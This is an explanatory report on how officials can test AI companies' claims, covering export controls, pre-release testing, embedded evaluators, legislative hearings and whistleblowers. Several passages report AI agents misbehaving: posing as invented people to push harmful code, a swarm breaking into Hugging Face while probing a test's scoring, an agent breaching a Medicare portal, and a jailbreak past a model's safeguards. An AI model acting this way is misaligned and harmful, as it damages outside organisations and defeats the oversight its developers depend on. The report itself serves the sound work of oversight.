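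Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger of findings about five months after Glasswing launched. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. Of the 26,153 findings Anthropic claimed, 2,736 had reached the ledger and maintainers had fixed 202. Among flaws for which the ledger listed both Claude's and the maintainers' severity ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claimed rate of genuine findings, now 91.4%, because Anthropic had withdrawn more entries than maintainers had fixed. The inflated severity ratings are a more serious problem than the withdrawals. Withdrawals outnumber fixes partly because fixing is slow, and the 245 withdrawn entries are 9% of the ledger, about what Anthropic's own rate would predict.

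It is still unclear how far ahead of its rivals Mythos was at finding software flaws. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds them better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details that would settle the matter. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, accepts that several public models can spot many of the same flaws, but says Mythos stands out for combining them into working attacks. Kahn's distinction fits UK AISI's results, which compared how well models carry out attacks, not how well they search real software for flaws.

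The April result also went out of date quickly, and an official who still relied on it after May would have underrated the model. That month the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed the institute's second simulation, which the April version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10.

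### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that blocked many requests about hacking and biology. A small number of trusted organisations received Mythos 5, the version without the strict safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring US permission before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

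The government had acted on a report from a company. It said that a trusted partner had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Gold reported for CNN, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, that the partner was Amazon. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It called the bypass narrow and said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass.

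The government and Anthropic agreed that Fable had a weakness but disagreed about whether it gave users anything dangerous that they could not get elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* sets out the government's side. Anthropic had itself decided that Mythos 5 was too risky for general release, so the case for releasing Fable depended on its safeguards. If people could easily get around them, the public had in effect received the riskier model. Anthropic answered that every company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, and that recalling models over one would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

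All the parties had other interests at stake:

- Anthropic had filed confidentially for its share sale on 1 June and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, according to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. It had every reason to describe the bypass as trivial.
- Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and it also develops models that compete with Anthropic's. Its report could cost it money as an investor and help it as a rival, so its motives are hard to read.
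- The government was defending a lawsuit that Anthropic had brought over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The National Security Agency was also reportedly using Mythos for its own cyberattacks, so the state had a use for the model as well as a fear of it.

Because the parties had such mixed motives, a test would have been far better evidence than any of their claims, and it could have been quick. Testers could have given the same tasks to Fable with the bypass and to GPT-5.5 without one, then compared the results. UK AISI had assessed Mythos Preview in less than a week.

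It is unclear whether the US government ran such a test. Anthropic says that US officials, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, and that nobody found a way around them that worked broadly. After the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but press accounts of the settlement mention no government test of the bypass. Around the time of the order, administration officials reportedly told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety. Officials may have had secret evidence that justified the order, but outsiders cannot tell, including foreign governments that have to decide whether to trust the model.

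Anthropic's executives, including the co-founder Tom Brown, negotiated an end to the dispute with Lutnick and other officials. On 26 June the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for later models. These promises concern Anthropic's conduct and don't settle whether Amazon or Anthropic was right about the bypass.

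Anthropic also began work with the government, Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is. The two sides had no such scale in June, and could agree on what the bypass did but disagree on whether it mattered. But several of the companies writing the scale will have their own models rated on it.

Kahn calls the resulting system a licensing regime in all but name, with officials making up the rules as they go. During the dispute, the government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said it did not want such a process to become permanent. Some of the damage remained after the order ended, because customers, especially in Europe, had learned they could lose access to an American model overnight.

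### When a company declines a test

Farrell points out that Britain's testing system relies entirely on companies' goodwill, whereas under the AI Act the EU's AI Office has some oversight of a model from the training stage if the company plans to sell it in Europe. Even the EU cannot require approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale.

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which draws on a *Financial Times* report. This caused concern in the British government, but the Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic. A year earlier, Anthropic had described giving government researchers models at several stages of development and changing its safeguards because of what they found. Testing after release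 can still find problems, but too late to change the launch.

The timing looked bad for Anthropic because weeks earlier UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs. In one run, an agent posed as invented people to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. The institute had connected the agents to the internet and switched off Anthropic's cyber safeguards, so the runs did not represent ordinary use. Anthropic then reported that severely harmful actions had fallen from roughly 80% of simulation runs with Mythos 5 to about 30% with Mythos 5.1. UK AISI was well placed to check that improvement but could not do so.

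Fear of another bad report is only one possible reason for the refusal. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time, but the same was true of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had let the institute test. Outside testing can also be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had seen its models act beyond the intended limits of a test, and Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations for similar reasons. These risks would more easily justify stricter conditions, such as a network sealed off from the internet, than a refusal. Neither Anthropic nor the British government has publicly explained the decision, according to Ticong's account of 10 September.

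### Outside reports on the Hugging Face break-in

Testers can ask for a model before release, but after an incident they need records. When a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could see the intrusion, but only OpenAI could see what the agents had been doing and why. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

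METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, and the research group Redwood Research then examined the case from outside. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how a cybersecurity test's scoring worked, not to steal its answers. This differs from the common account, repeated in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, that they were trying to cheat on the test. Officials would need different rules for agents that steal answers and for agents that attack outsiders out of something like curiosity.

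OpenAI decided how much METR could see. In July METR had proposed what outside investigators should ask in a thorough investigation of such an incident, what access they would need and how they should share their findings. Under the proposal, they would read transcripts, interview staff and study the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. No American law requires a company to allow this. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's report. OpenAI said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information, but two of them told reporters they thought they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, staff who saw the dismissals may tell the next investigators less.

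### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Amodei promised to bring in outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Altman then made the same promise. On 29 September Anthropic and OpenAI also signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

The pledges were a large change from earlier practice. In June, METR (2026) had noted in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. But METR had also published a critical review in May (METR, 2026), which found that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey.

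Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that nobody who has other significant business with a lab should do this work. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the $1 billion that The American Conservative described as payment to Accenture is the amount each company expects to invest in AI safety over five years.

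On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had started working inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, privileged legal advice or, usually, the design of the models. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's consent, though Anthropic can remove material in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. Other evaluators have fewer rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that those on the lowest of three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

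Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the arrangement, because banks get whole teams of examiners backed by decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Regulators also have the right to send examiners into banks, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

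In a separate project from 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers studied internal Anthropic data on how fast the company's models were improving. They estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with one of its models, and METR's estimate was higher because it included models not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An official who had only the public figure would have underestimated the pace.

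Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. Both reasons may be true, but an outsider cannot tell which one explains any particular cut. An evaluator can say publicly that a company has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, but only the company can act on that. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought from reading the report that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

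OpenAI has conceded less in the agreements it signed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months, and OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study one large training run, although it had asked to investigate internal incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

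AI labs have more influence over METR through access than through money, because they can decline to invite it back. METR's *Featured Research* page says that METR takes no payment for this work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

Testing would still have limits if evaluators had full access to a model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from test results about how a model will behave outside the test settings. This weakens reassurances more than warnings, because one completed attack shows that a model can carry it out, while ten failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it can't.

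### Claims that nobody outside can test

Officials will often have to respond to a company's claim before anyone has tested it, or after the company has refused a test. They can use the company's record to decide how far to discount the claim. In April, UK AISI confirmed within a week that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a real advance in attacking weak networks, but later reviewers accepted only about 60% of the model's severe ratings. Taking Anthropic at its word would therefore have misled officials. So would almost entirely discounting what AI companies say about their models until somebody independent has checked it, as the writer Cal Newport recommends (Newport, *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*). If Anthropic next announces a thousand severe flaws that its own model has rated, an estimate of five or six hundred is better than a thousand or none, and officials can revise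 the discount as more checks come in.

How strongly a government should act on an untested claim depends on how likely the claim is to be true and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a claimed danger would cause $20 billion of damage and a measure would prevent it. If the measure costs $1 billion, it is worth taking once the claim is more than 5% likely to be true. If it costs $10 million, the threshold is 0.05%. Asking businesses to install their updates easily meets this standard, even on the AI company's word alone. Switching off a model used by hundreds of millions of people may also meet it if the danger is great, but officials should then set a short deadline for an independent test and lift the order if the test does not support the claim. The June order had no such public deadline and lasted 18 days.

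Officials can also ask companies to make their claims easier to check later. A company that cannot reveal its evidence can still state which version of the model it tested, how many times it ran the test, which rival models it tried and what result would prove its claim wrong. It can also deposit the records with a testing body or publish a hash of them. If the company cites an outside evaluator, officials should find out whether the company approved the evaluator's text, as OpenAI did with METR's in June.

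A company that refuses a government access to its model should face some consequence. The UK government did not announce that it had lost the chance to test Mythos 5.1, and the public heard about it from unnamed people who spoke to a newspaper. UK AISI could publish a list of the models it has asked to test and the answers it received. A company with a good reason for refusing could then give it, and officials could treat an unexplained refusal as a reason to doubt the company's later claims about the model's safety.

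## Company witnesses before legislatures, 2023 to 2026

Government testers can sometimes run a model themselves, but legislators mostly have to rely on what the company tells them. Since 2023, committees in Washington, London and Sydney, as well as New York's city council, have questioned the leading AI companies, usually in public. Anyone can use the hearing records to compare a company's testimony with what it did afterwards.

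### What a hearing can and cannot extract

A congressional committee's majority chooses most of the witnesses, and the minority usually chooses one or two. When a committee invites a company, the company normally decides whom to send. It tends to send an executive or a member of its policy staff, so the researchers who ran the company's tests seldom testify.

An oath adds less than it appears to, because knowingly lying to a congressional committee can be a crime even without one. But no law punishes a witness for honestly not knowing the answer, or for answering a vague question accurately and adding nothing. A company can therefore legally tell a committee very little by sending someone who took no part in the decisions under discussion.

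A committee with subpoena power can order people to appear or to hand over documents. The documents are often more useful than the testimony, because staff wrote them without knowing that legislators would read them.

After a hearing, members of Congress can send the witness written questions, known as questions for the record. Members can use these to ask about details, such as which version of a model a company tested and when, that they rarely have time to pursue in the five minutes or so each gets at the hearing. The answers tend to be accurate and guarded because the company's lawyers usually review them.

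None of this tests whether a claim about a model is true. Congress once had its own experts for such questions in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it closed in 1995. Members can still compare a witness's answers with other witnesses' answers, documents and the company's earlier statements.

### The Senate in 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified under oath before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who often criticises AI companies. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would write. Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety standards under which models would be tested for dangerous abilities such as copying themselves onto other computers, and audits by independent experts.

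Marcus got a fuller answer from Altman on one point than the senators did. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked Altman about his worst fear and suggested that it might be the effect on jobs. Altman talked about jobs. Marcus, who was also testifying, told the senators that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

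Altman's reply to Kennedy's questions about money shows how a truthful answer can leave something out. He said he earned enough to pay for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. OpenAI has said on its website that he had a small indirect interest through a fund at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. This interest was probably a trivial incentive compared with his other reasons for wanting OpenAI to succeed. But nobody at the hearing asked about indirect holdings, and one written question could have settled the matter.

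Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July, alongside the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei said that current models could supply some of the hard-to-find steps, though unreliably. He warned that within two or three years models might supply all of them, and that many more people could then carry out large attacks. He asked for tighter security for chips and models, testing and auditing of new models, and funding for research on how to test them.

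The senators could not check the study because Anthropic withheld the details for fear of helping attackers, but they could later compare the forecast with events. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. This fits the forecast, but Anthropic made both the forecast and the later judgement, and failing to rule out that the model would help does not show that it would. Bengio and Russell gave the senators better support for taking the danger seriously, since neither worked for a frontier developer. Both had signed an open letter in spring 2023 calling for a six-month pause, which Amodei did not request.

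The subcommittee held six hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies all 15 hours of testimony and describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach's own list is more mixed. She writes that ten of sixteen witnesses came from industry but elsewhere counts 21 witnesses, which would make the share just under half. The ten include Marcus and Bengio, whom she labels as both academic and industry. The only witnesses from frontier developers were Altman and Amodei, both chief executives, unless one also counts Microsoft, whose president testified. The senators therefore questioned no serving lab researchers.

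Leach also noticed that caveats got lost. Altman told the senators he hoped AI would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but said OpenAI's systems could not yet do these things. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer and helping to stop climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses". He may have picked this up elsewhere. Optimism also came from outside the companies, and Russell put the potential value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.

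Her claim that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider limiting the companies' power is harder to accept. Altman proposed licensing at the first hearing, and in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published a plan for an independent body to license advanced models. Whether Altman wanted licensing to protect OpenAI from competitors is a separate question.

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, also organised nine closed "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives briefed senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the Senate never released a full record, so neither the public nor the press could assess the companies' claims. They believe the secrecy helped to stop AI legislation, which is hard to show because negotiations between the parties also broke down. Closed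 meetings can be useful when a company has security details that it should not publish. But outsiders cannot later check forecasts made in private, and Altman's and Amodei's public forecasts have been the most useful part of the 2023 record.

### The House of Lords inquiry

In Britain, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee began an inquiry into large language models in July 2023. It questioned 41 expert witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence, much of it from companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

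In its best-known contribution, OpenAI wrote that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". OpenAI had a large stake in the question because publishers and authors were suing it. In 2025 a group of researchers trained language models only on openly licensed and public-domain text, and the models did about as well as Meta's models of the same size from two years earlier. That doesn't refute a claim about the leading models, but it suggests that companies limited to such text could still build language models, though of lower quality. The committee was unpersuaded by OpenAI's claim and concluded that companies should not profit from other people's work without permission or payment.

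The committee's report, published in February 2024, is one of the few in which legislators examined their own exposure to company advice. The committee found a growing risk of regulatory capture because officials increasingly depended on outside expertise. It still wanted the government to keep its links with industry, but with added safeguards: people assigned to challenge policy proposals, better technical training for officials, checks on how new rules would affect competition, and public consultation on technical standards. The committee also judged warnings about threats to human existence to be exaggerated, so it had not simply adopted the companies' warnings.

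### What Altman asked for in 2023 and in 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, the Republican Ted Cruz, had called the hearing to discuss how America could win the AI race. The other witnesses were executives at Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, so the panel had no outside critic of the industry, as Marcus had been two years before.

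| Subject | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of models | A new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw the licences. | Requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". |
| Safety standards | The government should set them and test for dangerous abilities. | Government standards could help but were not necessary. |
| Form of the rules | A federal agency, with an international body similar to the one for nuclear energy. | One light-touch federal framework, because complying with fifty sets of state rules would be very difficult. |
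| Main request | Oversight of the most capable models. | Faster construction of data centres and power supply. |

Altman explained his new position to the senators mainly by saying that America's lead over China was not large and that a patchwork of laws would slow companies down. He had also begun to doubt that governments could keep up. In May 2024 he told the *All-In* podcast that he preferred an agency to detailed laws, because anything Congress wrote would be out of date within a year. In June 2025 he told the hosts of *Hard Fork* that he still wanted some rules for the most dangerous abilities but had lost some faith that policymakers could deal with fast-moving technology.

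These reasons only partly explain the change. If laws go out of date quickly, that is an argument for the kind of agency Altman proposed in 2023, one that can revise its rules. Competition with China is a better explanation, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the American industry in January 2025 with a cheap model close to the best American ones. But Altman already knew about Chinese competition in 2023.

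A new president had also revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety, and Cruz disliked the regulation that Blumenthal had favoured. OpenAI had earlier lobbied in Europe, so its private position may have changed less than Altman's public one. The transcripts alone cannot show whether his 2023 proposal was sincere.

OpenAI has since changed its position again. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called in an essay for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. This time the change followed new evidence, because OpenAI's own agents had broken into other organisations' computers.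 It also went against the White House, which made it less convenient than the 2025 change. Committees that hear from Altman could usefully ask him what would make him change his mind again.

### Warning the United Nations, apologising in Sydney

On 23 September 2026 Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council and told it that AI could endanger everyone. The Council invites guests to supply information, and they do not speak under oath. The member states then mostly read out prepared statements, so the executives faced little questioning. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had told the Council in July 2023 that governments could not leave the development of AI to companies alone. Such speeches put the companies' concerns on record but add little to what officials know about any particular model.

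Two weeks later, an Australian parliamentary committee wanted to know about something that OpenAI's software had already done. In June an OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages:

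| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past test and training runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
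| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security weakness. |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach. |
| 6 October | OpenAI testifies. |
| 23 November | The government releases almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. |

Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology. Kwon gave two reasons for the delay. He testified that OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before it told anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and written to technical contacts instead of ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits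 response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

Both reasons are plausible, but the committee could not check them at the hearing. The government's emails show when OpenAI's message arrived and how slowly officials in Canberra passed it on. Only OpenAI's internal messages could show why the company took four weeks after recording the breach to send the email.

Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it. His answer reflects worse on Services Australia than on OpenAI, and it gives the company credit for coming forward. It was still the most useful thing the committee heard, because a government that cannot detect such a break-in depends on the developer to report it. That is a strong argument for making reports compulsory, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee that they would welcome such a rule.

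Officials can check some of the witnesses' claims later. Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify victims immediately, even with partial information, and that it had told the state of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours. He also said that OpenAI knew of no further cases involving Australian websites. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. The committee could not repeat the search, but if somebody finds a case, it can take that into account when judging Anthropic's later assurances.

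### New York City

On 5 October, the day before Kwon's testimony, all 51 members of the New York City Council held a nearly ten-hour hearing on AI safety. The Council cannot regulate AI nationally, but it was considering ten bills, including one on outside checks of AI systems and another on a way to shut models down. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed to testify on oath after the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, threatened to subpoena them, according to Key4biz's *New York chiama a testimoniare Anthropic, OpenAI, Google e Meta*. SpaceX's AI business was subpoenaed but did not attend.

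The four companies sent policy staff to the New York City Council's AI oversight hearing. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* quotes letters in which OpenAI and Meta had already described their safety work in general terms; Meta called safety "core to everything we do". Menin asked each company to quantify the worst-case risk. None of the four could, according to *More likely than not that humanity loses control* (Stan, 2026). In the *Wall Street Journal*, Dugan reports that Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, answered "I don't know" and added that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable.

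The Council could have learned more about Anthropic's view from the newspapers. According to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". This was a personal guess, and it addressed a slightly different question from Menin's. But a committee that collects executives' public estimates before a hearing can ask the companies' staff whether they agree, and why.

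Three former lab researchers gave the Council their views of the risk. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said that the companies might wrongly believe they had solved their safety problems. Coxon appeared voluntarily, while the Council had subpoenaed the other two.

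The former researchers' estimates are no easier to check than Amodei's, and their candour does not make them accurate. Their factual claims were more useful to the Council. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully. Kokotajlo said that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations" (tests of whether they would behave as intended) (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). He also said that OpenAI took days to find out about the attack, which agrees with OpenAI's own account. The Council could ask the companies for records on the code and the evaluation scores.

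The company witnesses' ignorance was less informative. When a member asked about OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers, Dwyer said she had not been involved and did not know whether they had lost their jobs for sharing information. That may well have been true, but OpenAI could have sent a witness who knew.

Menin also asked the four companies to promise under oath not to release a model that failed an internal test or an outside evaluation, according to ABC Color's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo de Nueva York* (2026). Such a promise would mean little without a definition of failure, since a company can set its own pass mark. An oath is also better suited to facts about the past, which prosecutors can investigate, than to promises about the future.

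SpaceX complied with the subpoena after the Council threatened to ask a state court to enforce it, and sent a senior director of government affairs to testify on 16 October. Menin called the testimony "simply unacceptable", according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

In these hearings, the heads of frontier developers appeared in person to discuss the future of AI but sent others to answer for what their companies had done. There are too few cases to call this a rule. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes chips rather than frontier models, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December to answer for his own conduct, in one private and one public session.

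Government investigators asked the four most-used AI platforms for help planning a terrorist attack on the United States, and all four produced proposals, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. The incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee is preparing hearings on the results for the new Congress. Senators may be better prepared than at earlier hearings, and companies will have to explain a test that somebody else ran, which is much harder than describing their own safety work in general terms.

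### Evidence in writing

Most organisations never testify at a hearing, but anyone can send written comments when a government asks for them. The mix of respondents depends on how the government asks. *Lost in Translation* (2025) found that when Australia invited comments on AI, individuals sent 36% of the replies, companies 24%, and universities and think tanks 15%. The proportions were quite different in the two other countries it examined.

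American federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected the comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They excluded comments shorter than two pages, which came mostly from individuals, and near-identical comments from mass campaigns. Businesses wrote 709 of the remaining 2,664 comments, more than any other group.

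They then used language models to find every source each comment cited, and compared the number of citations in comments of equal length. A typical business comment cited about four sources. The figures below show how other groups compared.

| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times |
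| Government body | 2.15 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times |
| Individual | 0.62 times |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, the widest gap for any type of source. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave legal arguments to their associations.

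Tran and colleagues also checked how often commenters cited their own work. Of the 779 commenters in this analysis, 38 accounted for 55% of self-citations. These 38 included 10 businesses, 13 civil society organisations and 9 universities. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities, though Tran and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory.

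They conclude that there is little sign that public comments alone let industry capture regulators. But the comparison holds length constant, so it cannot show whether companies sent officials longer submissions than others did. Counting citations also misses information that only a developer has. If a lab described an unpublished test result, it would have nothing to cite, so its comment would look poor in evidence even if officials could not have learned of the result from anyone else.

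The business group also includes every kind of company, from hospitals to software firms, so the averages may not describe the few frontier developers. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the comments changed anything, because many of the proposals have not yet led to a rule. They cite earlier research on other subjects that found businesses had more influence on final rules than other commenters did. Companies can also make their case to officials in meetings, which the citation counts don't cover.

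## Current and former employees who contradict their employers

Companies choose who speaks for them at hearings, so officials also listen to people no company sent. An employee who publicly contradicts the company seems like an ideal witness because they know the models from the inside and have no obvious reason to exaggerate. A few lab researchers have come close to this ideal, but most have had other interests, and former employees' knowledge starts to go out of date as soon as they leave.

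Shares are the easiest of these interests to assess. A former researcher who keeps vested shares in a lab will lose money if a warning leads to rules that hurt the lab, which makes the warning more credible. A new job can make a warning less credible. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable future AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Within two weeks he joined Anthropic, which recruits partly on its reputation for taking safety more seriously than OpenAI does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, later started an investment fund based on his forecast that AI will advance very fast.

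Some critics also belong to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. They have for years treated human extinction through AI as one of the world's most urgent problems, and many safety researchers came to the field through the movement. Before Helen Toner joined OpenAI's board, she worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the movement. Witnesses who share convictions can interpret an ambiguous event in the same way, so officials should not treat their views as fully independent.

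Employees who resign and go public are likely to be the most worried. Officials seldom hear from those who saw the same evidence but stayed because they were less alarmed or had more to lose.

### What staff may legally say

Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later testified in New York, refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI dropped the terms that month and released most former staff from their agreements. Two months later Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements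 had also banned criticism, and said it would not enforce the ban against people who raised safety concerns.

Former staff must still keep trade secrets and other confidential information, so a researcher can say that a lab is reckless but may not be free to show the test result that proves it.

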